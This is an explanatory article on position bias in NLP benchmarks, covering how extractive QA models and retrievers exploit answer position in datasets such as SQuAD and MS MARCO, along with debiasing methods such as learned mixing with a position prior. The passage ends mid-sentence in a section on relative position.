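# Position bias in NLP benchmarks: how models exploit where answers sit in a text, and what it does to test scores

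## What position bias is and why a test score can hide it

A language model has position bias if it does better, or scores a text higher, when the relevant content is in certain positions. These positions are usually at the start of the text (primacy bias) and occasionally at the end (recency bias). Researchers have found position bias in systems that answer questions about a passage, news summarizers, search ranking models, and large language models given long prompts.

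Position bias is easy to miss because many benchmarks have most of their answers near the start of the text. On these benchmarks, a model that handles the start well and the rest badly can still get a good score.

### Benchmarks, tasks and scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers that researchers use to compare models. Developers train a model on one part of the set, then test it on another part that they didn't use for training. Benchmarks often also include a development set, a second held-out part for checking the model during development, and many published results come from it.

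*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes a widely used example, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. The researchers randomly divided 536 Wikipedia articles into training (80%), development (10%) and test (10%) sets. Crowdworkers then read paragraphs from the articles, wrote 107,785 questions about them and highlighted each answer in the paragraph.

The task is extractive question answering, in which a model answers a question by marking a span of words in a given passage. In one SQuAD passage about rain and snow, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity", in the first sentence. Another question asks where water droplets collide with ice crystals, and the answer, "within a cloud", comes two sentences later. A typical model assigns every word in the passage one probability of being the first word of the answer and another of being the last, and uses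 these to output a start position and an end position.

The usual score is F1, which measures word overlap between the predicted and the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose the correct answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model predicts "monsoon trough". Both predicted words appear in the correct answer, so precision is 1. They cover two of its four words (SQuAD's scoring ignores articles), so recall is 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, which is about 0.67, or 67 on the 100-point scale. The benchmark score is the average F1 over all questions.

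Retrieval is a different task, in which a system searches a large collection for documents relevant to a query. A dense retriever turns the query and each document into separate vectors and ranks the documents by similarity. A re-ranker reads the query together with each candidate text and reorders the candidates by relevance. It is generally more accurate than a dense retriever but much slower. Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking*, put the added delay at seconds per query, compared with a few milliseconds for comparing vectors computed in advance. A faster method therefore usually picks the candidates first.

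Two scores are common here, MRR and nDCG@10. MRR, or mean reciprocal rank, is the average over queries of one divided by the rank of the first relevant result. If that result comes first, second and fourth on three queries, MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or 0.58. nDCG@10 runs from 0 to 1, covers only the top ten results and gives more credit to relevant results placed higher. For a query with a single relevant document, it is 1 / log₂(rank + 1) within the top ten and 0 below that, so first place scores 1, second 0.63 and tenth 0.29.

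### Skew in the data, bias in the model

A dataset has position skew when answers or relevant text fall in some positions far more often than in others. SQuAD is moderately skewed. *Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that 28,263 of the 87,599 training answers, or 32%, are in the first sentence of the passage. MS MARCO, a collection of web texts paired with real Bing search queries, is far more skewed. *Understanding Performance of Long-Document Ranking Models through Comprehensive Evaluation and Leaderboarding* (Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues, 2022) estimates that 85.9% of relevant passages in MS MARCO's full documents begin within the first 477 tokens (words or pieces of words).

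Skewed data can produce a biased model, but either can occur without the other. Yu, Han and Park (2026) found mild biases toward the start or end of a text in models that had not yet been trained for retrieval (*Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*).

Answer positions in a dataset can become skewed in several ways. Writers of news and web pages tend to put the main point first, a convention called the inverted pyramid, and Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024), in *Dwell in the Beginning*, found that relevant passages in MS MARCO documents start at a median of 746 characters into the text. How a project shows texts to its annotators can matter too. MS MARCO's annotators judged a list of ten passages per question, and Hofstätter and colleagues suspect this favored passages with early answers. Shortening long texts removes late answers. Ko and colleagues, for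 example, trimmed the news articles in the NewsQA dataset to under 300 words and dropped the questions that had become unanswerable. Automatic question generation can also favor some parts of a document. Chan and Chan (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, asked ChatGPT-4 and Llama-3.3 for 20 questions on each of three documents, and both models drew disproportionately on the beginning and the end.

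Three documents is a very small sample. The last of these sources of bias also looks avoidable. In *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave their question-writing model a randomly chosen part of each document to ask about, and the relevant spans ended up spread broadly over the texts. Yu and colleagues got a less even spread when they requested questions on the beginning, middle and end of each document. They kept only the questions that three re-rankers all matched to the intended third, and 335,650 of the remaining 481,236 were about the beginning. It is hard to tell from these counts whether the question writer or the filter caused the imbalance.

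The order of the options in a multiple-choice question can also affect a model's answer, and the order in which a model acting as judge sees two answers can affect its judgment. These effects depend on the order of whole options or answers, whereas position bias concerns where the relevant content lies inside a text.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on a dataset without using the skill the dataset is meant to test. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used this idea to connect many odd failures in machine learning, and their toy example involves position. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new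 pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing on pictures that broke it.

The network could have classified the training pictures correctly by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by location. Nothing in the pictures favors shape over the other two, though people find it the obvious choice. The network's design also affected which rule it learned. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, a type that applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have used location in this way. They think more data would not help much, since large real-world datasets usually contain plenty of shortcuts too.

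In a reading task, the equivalent shortcut is to take the answer from the first sentence. A softer version ignores the words and guesses from the position prior, which is the share of training answers found at each position. In the passage about precipitation, the first-sentence rule can find "gravity" but not "within a cloud". The question answered by "within a cloud" is therefore an anti-shortcut example, a question on which a given shortcut gives the wrong answer.

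Position bias can be partial. A model can match words between question and passage and still favor candidates that appear early. In an extreme case, this preference dominates. When Ko and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, only on questions with first-sentence answers, it reached an F1 of just 37.48 on SQuAD's development set, compared with 85.06 after training on the same number of randomly chosen questions. Yu and colleagues hypothesize that dense retrievers become biased in the same way, because training rewards any feature that separates relevant documents from irrelevant ones, and features tied to early positions can do this when the evidence nearly always comes early.

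### What an average leaves out

Divide the test questions into groups by where the answer lies. Let pₖ be the share of test answers at position k, and sₖ the model's average score on those questions. The overall score is then

S = Σₖ pₖ × sₖ

This identity holds for any score that is a plain average over questions, as F1, MRR and nDCG@10 usually are, provided each question belongs to exactly one group. The sₖ describe the model, while the pₖ come entirely from the dataset.

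The pₖ can matter a lot. Suppose model A scores 90 when the answer is in the first sentence and 20 when it is anywhere else, while model B scores 75 wherever the answer is.

| Share of answers in the first sentence | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76 | 75 |
| 50% | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 20 = 55 | 75 |

A wins by one point on the first test and loses by twenty on the second, although neither model has changed. The two tie when about 79% of the answers are in the first sentence, so a model as lopsided as A comes out ahead only when the test is heavily skewed. If about a third of the answers were in the first sentence, as in SQuAD, A would score around 44.

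A reader who sees only the 76 can't tell how well the model does on later answers. On the 80% test, a model could get that total by scoring 95 on the first sentence and 0 elsewhere, or 70 on the first sentence and 100 elsewhere. Very high totals are more informative. A total of 95 on the same test requires at least 75 on the later answers, because a perfect record on the first sentence contributes only 80 points. There is less room for a hidden weakness as scores approach the maximum, but at any given high score there is more room on a more skewed test. With a 50/50 split, a total of 95 would require at least 90 on the later answers.

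Test questions normally come from the same source as the training questions, and a random split gives both sets nearly the same pₖ. In SQuAD the first sentence holds 32% of the training answers and 34% of the development answers (3,637 of 10,570). Training lowers the average error over the training questions, so failing at a rare position raises that error only slightly. It also lowers the test score only slightly, because the score weights positions in almost the same proportions. Adding test questions does not help, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of S without changing the weights.

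Held-out tests catch overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training examples that don't hold for new ones. They miss a position shortcut because new questions from the same source also have their answers mostly in the first sentence. According to Geirhos and colleagues, distinguishing a shortcut from the intended solution requires data that differ systematically from the training set. BERT's score of 37.48 on SQuAD revealed the shortcut because the development set, unlike the altered training set, had answers in every part of the passage.

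If the texts a model is used on have the same skew as the test, 76 seems to be the correct forecast and A the better choice, if only by a point. That condition is plausible for news or web pages, where writers do put the main point first. Ko and colleagues grant that exploiting position can help on a matching test set, but object that nobody can guarantee such a match in practice. Hofstätter and colleagues go further for short passages of a few sentences, where they see no reason to prefer any position. They conclude that a skewed test set makes models look more effective than they are. The disagreement depends on what the score is used for, since it can accurately forecast performance on texts with the same pₖ but badly misstate how well a model reads a whole passage.

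The obvious remedy is to report the sₖ separately. Anyone can do this for SQuAD, because the dataset records where each answer is, though a position with no test answers would stay unmeasured. A low score on late answers would not prove position bias, however. Late evidence requires a long text, and Zeng and colleagues point out that a model may fail on such texts simply because of their length. The sₖ are harder to compute for retrieval. According to Zeng and colleagues, BEIR and MMTEB, two standard collections of retrieval tests, label documents as relevant without recording where the relevant part is. This is not true of all of BEIR, since Yu and colleagues located the evidence in three of its datasets, SciFact, HotpotQA and FEVER, using annotations that came with them.

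## SQuAD: training only on answers in the first sentence

Ko and colleagues turned SQuAD's moderate position skew into a total one by removing every training question whose answer was outside the first sentence of its passage. They trained three models on the remaining questions and tested them on the unaltered development set, where BERT's F1 was 37.48. They also looked for position bias inside BERT and tried several ways to prevent it, one of which worked very well.

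### How a model marks an answer

BERT breaks the question and the passage into tokens and represents each token as a vector. It then adds a second vector for the token's position in the input, from 1st to 512th. Twelve layers mix information between tokens, so the final vector for token i, hᵢ, can reflect the token's meaning, context and position.

To find where the answer starts, the model takes the dot product of each hᵢ with a learned vector w. This gives every token a score zᵢ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

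pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model uses another learned vector in the same way for the end of the answer. Training lowers the loss −log p(start) − log p(end), where p(start) and p(end) are the probabilities the model gives to the correct answer's first and last tokens. The loss is close to zero when both probabilities are close to 1.

This design is popular because it limits the model's choices. A passage of n tokens offers only n candidates for each end of the answer, whereas a model that writes its answer out has to choose from a whole vocabulary at every step. But the training target is a position, so if the right tokens are always early ones, the model can lower its loss by giving high scores to early positions, whatever words are in them. Ko and colleagues suspected that this would happen whenever the answer positions in the training data were clustered tightly enough.

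### What happened to the scores

The researchers split each passage into sentences with a standard tool and kept the 28,263 training questions with answers in the first sentence. For comparison, they drew an equally large random sample of training questions. The models were BiDAF, a question answering system from 2017, and the newer BERT and XLNet, which learn from large amounts of ordinary text before being trained on questions. The table gives F1 on the full development set.

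| Training data | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 87,599 questions | 76.46 | 88.63 | 89.24 |
| 28,263 random questions | 70.52 | 85.06 | 88.32 |
| 28,263 first-sentence questions | 27.92 | 37.48 | 45.27 |
| The same, with passages cut to the first sentence | 63.21 | 81.18 | 82.84 |
| The same, with sentences shuffled | 65.20 | 81.90 | 86.18 |

Losing two-thirds of the questions at random cost BERT less than 4 points. Losing the same number by position cost it 51.

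The loss was almost entirely on later answers. BERT scored 85.81 on the development questions with first-sentence answers and 12.12 on the others, all of which are anti-shortcut examples for the first-sentence rule. The first group has 3,637 of the 10,570 questions and the second has 6,933, so the weighted average from the previous section gives

S = (3,637 / 10,570) × 85.81 + (6,933 / 10,570) × 12.12 = 29.53 + 7.95 = 37.48

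which is the published total. If the development set had been as skewed as the training set, the total would have been 85.81. That is slightly above the 85.06 that BERT reached on the whole development set after training on the random sample, and nobody looking at it would have suspected a problem.

BiDAF shows the same pattern, scoring 72.91 on first-sentence answers and 4.34 on the rest. XLNet's published scores are 87.24 and 16.77, which combine to 41.0 rather than the published overall score of 45.27. At least one of the three numbers must be wrong, but the pattern is clear either way. Ko and colleagues think XLNet did somewhat better because it encodes the distances between tokens rather than their absolute positions. That may be right, but XLNet also differs from BERT in other ways, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of position encoding.

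The last two rows of the table show that BERT's F1 rose by 44 points when it trained on the same questions and the same sentences in shuffled order. The low score without shuffling was evidently due to the position of the answers rather than the kind of questions. Questions about opening sentences might be unusual, with a lot of definitions and dates, but BERT could still learn from them to answer other questions.

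Cutting the training passages to their first sentence worked nearly as well, which is more surprising because the answers stayed in the same early positions. Ko and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on where answers fall relative to the length of the input. In full passages, early tokens are sometimes answers and late tokens never are, so BERT can learn to avoid late tokens. It can't learn this from one-sentence passages because they have no late tokens. BERT could then handle full-length passages at test time, even though it had trained for this task only on single sentences.

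Neither change works well as a general remedy. Answers might still cluster at certain positions within a sentence, and a model trained on shortened or scrambled passages can't learn to connect sentences. The second problem matters less on SQuAD because most of its questions need only one sentence of the passage.

Position also seems especially easy for models to learn. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) compared answer position with two other shortcuts on SQuAD and Natural Questions and found it the easiest to learn, with one exception.

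### Inside BERT

Ko and colleagues next tried to trace the bias through BERT's layers. For each token in the development passages, they measured the cosine similarity between the token's input word vector and its vector at a given layer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers treated it as the amount of "word information" the layer preserves.

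After training on first-sentence answers, BERT's last layer preserved more word information at the front of the passage than it did after training on all of SQuAD, and the amount dropped after the first few tokens. The researchers then measured the rank correlation between each layer's word information and the model's final scores for the start of the answer. This correlation was much higher in the biased model, especially in the last few layers. The researchers took this as evidence that the biased model's predictions depend heavily on the first few words.

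This evidence is indirect, because a vector can turn well away from its starting direction and still identify the word, so low similarity need not mean that information is lost. The researchers also tested a remedy based on this idea. They added a loss term that rewards BERT for keeping word information evenly across the passage, but F1 rose only from 37.48 to 39.96. The unevenness may be a side effect of the bias rather than its cause, although a stronger version of the term might have raised F1 further.

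In another remedy, the researchers drew 384 of the 512 slot numbers at random for each example, sorted them, and assigned them to the tokens in order. The words stayed in sequence, but a given word no longer had a fixed slot. F1 rose to 50.49 overall and was 34.63 on later answers. The first sentence still always had the lowest numbers, which probably explains why so much of the bias remained.

### Training alongside a position prior

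The remedy that worked adapts a method from *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, by Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019). They first build a simple model that uses only a known shortcut. They then train the main model together with this "bias-only" model, so that the main model gains little by learning the shortcut again. At test time they use the main model alone.

The bias-only model for answer position can be a table of counts. Ko and colleagues used two forms of the position prior. The sentence-level prior gives every token the share of answers found in its sentence, so in the biased training set it is 1 in the first sentence and 0 elsewhere. The word-level prior gives each word position the share of answers found there.

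During training, the method multiplies the main model's probability for each token, pᵢ, by the prior for that token, bᵢ, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is called a product of experts, and in logarithms it is

p̂ᵢ = softmax(log pᵢ + log bᵢ)

The loss depends on the combined probability p̂ᵢ. The prior is fixed, so training can lower the loss only by changing the main model.

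Suppose the main model assigns a probability of 0.5 each to the right answer in the first sentence and a wrong one in the third, and the prior favors the first sentence by 9 to 1. The combined probability of the right answer is 0.9, so its loss is −log 0.9, or 0.11, compared with 0.69 without the prior. Learning to prefer early sentences would therefore reduce the loss only slightly. If both candidates are in the first sentence, the prior multiplies them equally and the loss stays at 0.69. Training then pushes the model as strongly as before to learn which one answers the question.

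The prior must be removed at test time because it records where the training answers were, and keeping it would bias the predictions toward the first sentence again. Without it, the predictions rely on what the main model learned beyond position, which should work for answers anywhere in the passage.

Clark and colleagues also developed a version called learned mixing, in which the model decides for each example how strongly to apply the prior:

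p̂ᵢ = softmax(log pᵢ + g(X) log bᵢ)

g(X) is a positive number that the model computes from its internal vectors. A value of 1 gives the plain product, and a value near 0 removes almost all of the prior's effect.

They had found that the plain product can go wrong when a shortcut is more reliable on some examples than on others. In one test, they took a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another and added two markers to each example. The first usually gave away the label, and the second showed whether to trust the first. They then tested on data where the first marker was random. An untreated model got 63.2% right, the plain product 71.9% and learned mixing 75.8%. The ceiling was 78.9%, from a model trained without a useful marker. Under the plain product, the main model had learned to cancel out the bias-only model wherever that model was unreliable, and it kept doing so after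 the bias-only model was removed.

For BERT, the results after training on first-sentence answers were as follows.

| Remedy | First-sentence answers | Later answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.81 | 12.12 | 37.48 |
| Even word information | 86.17 | 15.72 | 39.96 |
| Random slot numbers | 80.73 | 34.63 | 50.49 |
| Word-level prior, plain product | 87.08 | 12.88 | 38.41 |
| Word-level prior, learned mixing | 86.56 | 13.43 | 38.59 |
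| Sentence-level prior, plain product | 87.06 | 18.73 | 42.24 |
| Sentence-level prior, learned mixing | 85.15 | 79.79 | 81.64 |

Only the last row comes close to the 85.06 from the random sample. That method raised the score on later answers by almost 68 points and lowered the score on first-sentence answers by less than one point. BERT did this without training on any examples whose answers came later in the passage. A simpler approach, giving more weight to the training examples that a shortcut gets wrong, couldn't have worked here because there were no such examples.

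Learned mixing also improved the other two models a lot, raising BiDAF to 62.84 and XLNet to 79.16, but they lost more on first-sentence answers, about 6 points for BiDAF and about 5 for XLNet.

### Why the plain product does so little

The prior can't explain the gap between 42.24 and 81.64, since both rows use the same one. Ko and colleagues report that g(X) averaged 7.42 during BERT's training and say this shows the need to balance the two sets of probabilities properly. Their equations suggest a more specific reason that they don't state, so the explanation that follows is an interpretation of the equations as printed.

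The printed equations set log bᵢ to 1 in the first sentence and 0 elsewhere. The plain product therefore multiplies the odds of a first-sentence token by only e¹, or about 2.7, while learned mixing with a coefficient of 7.42 multiplies them by e^7.42, or roughly 1,700. A true sentence-level prior would set bᵢ itself to 1 and 0. Its logarithm would then be 0 in the first sentence and minus infinity elsewhere, which would rule out every later token.

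In a passage of five equally long sentences, a main model with no preference among them puts 20% of its probability on the first. A factor of 2.7 raises the combined probability to 40%. Because the training answer is always in the first sentence, the main model can still lower its loss a good deal by shifting its own probability toward that sentence. A factor of 1,700 raises the combined probability to 99.8%, so the same shift could lower the loss very little.

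The incentive to favor the first sentence is the rate at which the loss falls as the main model's scores for all of that sentence's tokens rise together. This rate is 1 − P, where P is the combined probability of the first sentence. In this example, it is 0.8 with no prior, 0.6 with the plain product (three-quarters of the original incentive) and about 0.002 with learned mixing.

The same reading would explain why the word-level prior failed. Any one slot holds only a small share of the answers, so the values the equations use as logarithms are all close to 0. Even in a made-up example from the paper's appendix, where the most likely slot holds 30% of the answers, the largest factor is about 1.35. Ko and colleagues similarly say, in general terms, that the word-level prior is too soft to give a strong signal.

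Clark and colleagues saw large coefficients when working on a different SQuAD shortcut. Their bias-only model gave every token in a sentence the same score, and in one setting the coefficient averaged 5.16. They thought this happened because such a model is very weak, so the main model can often scale it up by a lot.

This depends partly on luck, however. On the printed definition, raising g(X) lowers the loss at the same rate, 1 − P, as raising the main model's own scores for the first sentence. The loss therefore doesn't determine which of them will account for the preference for early answers. In the experiment where Clark and colleagues got 5.16, the coefficient had first settled at 0.13, leaving the bias-only model almost unused until they added a penalty to the loss. Ko and colleagues also tried the penalty, but it made little difference because their coefficient was already large.

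A stronger prior can also lower scores. In *Look to the Right*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) applied the same two methods to relative position, the distance from the answer to the nearest word that the passage shares with the question. In one experiment, they trained BERT only on answers right next to a shared word, with a prior that gave every other position a probability of zero. On test questions where the answer came just before a shared word, a type included in training, the plain product cut F1 from 90.88 to 52.37. Learned mixing kept it at 90.47 and improved scores for positions missing from training.

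Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) report what looks like the same problem with other shortcuts in *Think Twice*. When their bias-only model was almost certain of the right answers, it trained the main model to avoid those answers, so they had to scale down the bias-only model's probabilities. A sentence-level prior is probably safer because, however strongly it favors the first sentence, the main model still has to find the answer within that sentence.

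### Other sentences and other datasets

Ko and colleagues found the same effect when they repeated the experiment separately with answers from the second, third and fourth sentences, and from the fifth onward. Their code repository, *position bias*, includes all five training sets, which together cover all but 187 of SQuAD's training questions. The scores are BERT's F1 on the full development set.

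| Where the training answers are | Training questions | No remedy | Learned mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st sentence | 28,263 | 37.48 | 81.64 |
| 2nd sentence | 20,593 | 43.14 | 80.36 |
| 3rd sentence | 15,567 | 52.89 | 77.91 |
| 4th sentence | 10,379 | 58.01 | 73.72 |
| 5th sentence or later | 12,610 | 66.69 | 72.30 |

BERT without a remedy for position bias scores higher when it is trained on answers from later sentences, even though those training sets are mostly smaller. The first sentence always starts at the beginning of the passage, but where the fourth starts depends on the length of the three before it, so position is a less reliable guide to the answer. Position is even less reliable in the last group, which covers several sentences. XLNet shows a broadly similar trend. BiDAF does not, and its F1 stays below 28 in every group.

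The plain product also helps more in some of these cases, raising XLNet's F1 from 58.74 to 76.55 with fourth-sentence answers. This would make sense if the product removes a fixed amount of preference, which would matter more when the model has less of it. One of BERT's results for the plain product is unusable. For second-sentence answers, the paper gives an F1 of 50.38 and an exact-match score of 52.89, but F1 can't be lower than exact match because every exact match scores 100 in F1.

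The researchers then used NewsQA, which is based on CNN articles, and Natural Questions, which pairs real Google queries with passages. From each, they made two training sets of equal size, one with answers in the first sentence and one with answers anywhere else. Models trained on the complete sets score higher, but those sets are also larger, so the fair comparison is between the two equal-sized sets.

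| Training set | No remedy | Learned mixing |
|---|---|---|
| NewsQA, first sentence (17,000) | 27.99 | 44.50 |
| NewsQA, later sentences (17,000) | 56.15 | 58.22 |
| Natural Questions, first sentence (40,000) | 56.79 | 72.83 |
| Natural Questions, later sentences (40,000) | 49.59 | 60.63 |

On NewsQA, training only on first-sentence answers lowers the score far more than training on later-sentence answers, while on Natural Questions the later-sentence set gives the lower score. Each score is an average over a development set with its own mix of answer positions, and the paper doesn't give that mix or the scores for each group, so the difference shouldn't be read as two different kinds of bias. If many of the development answers in Natural Questions are in the first sentence, for example, a model that has learned to avoid that sentence will do badly for that reason alone. The paper also has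 no random sample of equal size for either dataset, so it is unclear how much position lowers each score.

The gains from learned mixing are easier to interpret, because each is the difference between the scores of two models trained on the same questions and given the same test. They range from 2 to about 16 points. Ko and colleagues write that their methods prevent the drop in all cases, but this overstates the NewsQA result, where the first-sentence model scores 44.50, still well behind the later-sentence model.

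### Training on all of SQuAD

These results don't show that ordinary SQuAD scores are inflated. BERT trained on the full set scored 88.68 F1 on first-sentence answers and 88.61 on later ones, so changing the mix of answer positions in the test could move the overall score by at most 0.07 points. The remedies had almost nothing to correct, and overall F1 moved only from 88.63 to 88.87 with the plain product and to 88.44 with learned mixing.

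Mikula and colleagues found a similar result with a different measure. They divided the development questions by which sentence holds the answer, repeatedly drew samples of 800 from each group, and counted only the gap between the two ranges of scores. For BERT and the other models they tested, the gap for answer position was zero. The measure is deliberately cautious and could miss a difference of a few points, but the scores on the full development set make one unlikely.

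These figures could still mask some bias. The group of later answers combines those in the second sentence with those in the tenth, so its average might not show a weakness near the end of long passages. First-sentence questions might also be slightly harder than the rest, which would mask a small advantage. Neither effect could mask a gap as large as the one between 85.81 and 12.12.

The experiment is best understood as a stress test, since every training answer was in the first sentence. Three quite different models learned the position shortcut under that condition, and a test set with the same skew would not have revealed it. BERT showed no visible sign of the shortcut when 32% of the training answers were in the first sentence. Ko and colleagues didn't test any share between 32% and 100%, so their results don't show how much skew a model needs to learn the shortcut. It is therefore unclear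 whether models would learn it from a collection like MS MARCO's full documents, where Boytsov and colleagues put the share of early passages at 85.9%.

The study also covers only single paragraphs and models that answer by marking positions in the text. Ko and colleagues expected models that write out their answers to suffer less, but did not test this. Their remedy may not work for such models. According to *Self-Supervised Position Debiasing for Large Language Models* (2024), methods of this kind hardly transfer, because there are too many possible outputs to estimate the bias over. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found pronounced position bias in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and almost none in models that reason at length before answering. Dense retrievers are still strongly affected by where evidence appears in their training data. Yu and colleagues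 shifted a retriever's preference from the start of a text to the end by changing the position of the evidence in its training examples.

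## SQuAD and Natural Questions: position compared with other shortcuts

Position is only one of several shortcuts that models can learn from an ordinary dataset. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa made three shortcuts available to models and found that the models preferred position. They also measured how many anti-shortcut examples it takes to offset that preference, which fills in part of the range between 32% and 100% that Ko and colleagues did not test.

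### Three shortcuts that all work

The first shortcut takes the answer from the first sentence. The second, word matching, looks for the answer in the sentence that most resembles the question. The third, type matching, picks a phrase of the kind the question asks for, such as a date for a "when" question.

The researchers trained models on questions that all three shortcuts answer correctly. Suppose a passage opens with "The bridge opened in 1932", contains no other date, and comes with the question "When was the bridge opened?" All three shortcuts lead to 1932, so the training answers don't favor any one of them. Similarly, a network could tell the stars and moons apart by shape, size or location.

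Some test questions could be answered correctly only with the first-sentence rule, because another sentence matched the question better and the passage contained several phrases of the right type. Others could be answered only with word matching, or only with type matching. On both SQuAD and Natural Questions, BERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained on much more text, did best on the questions where only position worked.

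Those questions should be hard for a model that reads the passage, because word overlap offers little help and there are several plausible candidate answers. The high scores are therefore unlikely to be due to easier questions.

A plausible reason for the preference is that position is simpler to use. BERT can favor early tokens without using the question. Word matching requires comparing the question with every sentence, and type matching requires identifying what kind of answer the question calls for and which phrases are of that kind.

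### Measuring how easy a shortcut is to learn

The researchers also compared the shortcuts by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit a dataset's answers to someone who already has the questions and passages. The sender and the receiver share a model that learns as the answers arrive. An answer to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so the total is

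L = Σₜ −log₂ p(yₜ | xₜ, earlier examples)

where xₜ is the t-th question with its passage and yₜ is its answer. In practice, researchers usually retrain the model after each block of examples rather than after every one.

In a 128-token passage, a model that has learned nothing about where answers occur gives every token equal probability, so encoding the start of the answer takes log₂ 128, or 7 bits. If the first sentence has 16 tokens and the model has learned only that answers are in that sentence, encoding the start takes log₂ 16, or 4 bits. The model saves 3 bits per question without understanding the text. A rule that takes thousands of examples to learn saves less in total than an equally good rule that takes fifty, because the model saves nothing until it learns the rule. A low minimum description length (MDL) therefore reflects both how useful a pattern is and how quickly a model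 learns it.

With BERT, the minimum description length (MDL) was shortest on both datasets when the position shortcut was available. The same was true of RoBERTa on Natural Questions, but on SQuAD, word matching made the task easier for RoBERTa than position did. RoBERTa still relied on position over the other two shortcuts on SQuAD when all three were available, so MDL does not fully predict which shortcut a model will use. MDL also measures how easy the whole task is, and a set of questions can be easy for reasons unrelated to the shortcut that defines it.

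A third kind of evidence concerns the loss landscape, in which each setting of a model's parameters is a point on a map, the loss is the height of the ground there, and training moves downhill. The researchers started from the parameters of models that had learned a shortcut, moved away in two random directions and recorded how the loss changed. The more easily models learned a shortcut, the deeper and flatter the valley around it was, and training should find a wide, deep valley more easily.

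These plots are suggestive at best. BERT has more than 100 million parameters, and a slice along two random directions can miss the steep ones entirely. Flatness also depends on the scale of the parameters, which can often change without affecting the model's output. And the plots show the loss only around the final parameters, not along the path training took to reach them. The tests with competing shortcuts are much better evidence, since they measure directly which rule a model uses.

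### How many counterexamples it takes

The last experiment in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* varied the share of anti-shortcut examples in training sets of 5,000 questions. For position, these were questions whose answers came after the first sentence. BERT scored equally well on first-sentence and later answers when about 70% of the training questions were anti-shortcut, so at an even split it still did better on first-sentence answers.

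Ordinary SQuAD is very close to this balance point. About 68% of its training questions have answers after the first sentence, and BERT trained on all of them did equally well on both groups, as expected from the experiment. Neither paper makes this comparison, and the match may be partly a coincidence. Seventy percent of 5,000 questions is only 3,500, while a dataset of SQuAD's size would contain more than twice as many anti-shortcut examples at a share of just 10%. If the number of these examples matters as well as their share, a large dataset could be much more skewed without producing a gap.

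The researchers found that the more learnable a shortcut was, the smaller the share of anti-shortcut examples needed to equalize the scores. This seems surprising, since a more learnable shortcut ought to need more correction. A likely explanation is that the balance point also depends on how hard the anti-shortcut questions are. An answer in the fourth sentence is no harder to recognize than one in the first, but a question that shares few words with the sentence that answers it is harder for almost any reader, so a model may need many more examples of that kind before its scores are equal. Equal scores are therefore a convenient target when correcting for position, but may be the wrong one for word matching.

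### What models learn first

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, studied the order in which models learn. They looked at type matching and word matching, not position. They built pairs of SQuAD questions in which one version could be answered with a shortcut and the other required recognizing a paraphrase.

For type matching, the researchers reworded the question by machine-translating it from English to German, then Chinese, then back to English. They kept the original passage in the hard version and removed sentences containing other candidates of the right type from the shortcut version. In one passage, Martin Luther enters university in 1501 and receives his master's degree in 1506, and the question asks when he graduated. The shortcut version mentions only 1506, so a model can answer correctly by finding the only date. For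 word matching, the researchers reworded the answer sentence instead, and the shortcut version included both the original sentence and the reworded one.

When BERT trained on only one version of the type-matching questions, it reached an F1 of 90 on its training set after 250 steps with the shortcut and 350 without it. The questions with the shortcut also required less of the model's capacity. BERT could reach an F1 of 91 on them with only 96 units in its last layer switched on, but needed 384 for those without it.

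These differences don't show that BERT used the shortcut, because deleting competing sentences makes a passage easier for a careful reader too. The more informative experiments trained models on a mixture of the two versions and tracked their scores over time.

In every mixture, scores on the shortcut questions rose first. When 90% of the type-matching questions had a shortcut, BiDAF reached about 85 on shortcut questions, while its score on hard questions barely changed for the next 800 steps. When only 10% had a shortcut, the gap between the two groups peaked at 27 points, then narrowed to 24 as the model improved on the hard questions.

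Lai and colleagues suggest that training follows the easiest way to lower the loss, and that too few unsolved questions then remain to push the model to learn anything harder. If a model answers all the shortcut questions and none of the others, 10% of the training set remains unsolved when 90% of it is shortcuts, compared with 90% when only 10% is shortcuts. In the first case, most training steps correct almost nothing. BiDAF scored 55 on the hard questions after training on a set with 90% shortcuts, compared with 69 after training on hard questions alone.

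The 24-point gap that remained with 90% hard questions also fits the explanation above for the different balance points, since adding anti-shortcut examples can't make a hard question as easy as its simplified version. The same account of training should apply to position, which models seem to learn even more readily than the other two shortcuts, but Lai and colleagues did not test position. They shuffled the sentences in their word-matching passages so that sentence order could not reveal the answer.

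### Distance from a shared word

Spreading answers evenly over the passage would remove the first-sentence shortcut but leave another positional cue. Answers tend to be close to words that also appear in the question. In *Look to the Right*, Shinoda and colleagues define an answer's relative position, d, as its signed distance to the nearest such word.

Number the words of the passage, and let the answer run from word s to word e. A shared word at position j gets the value

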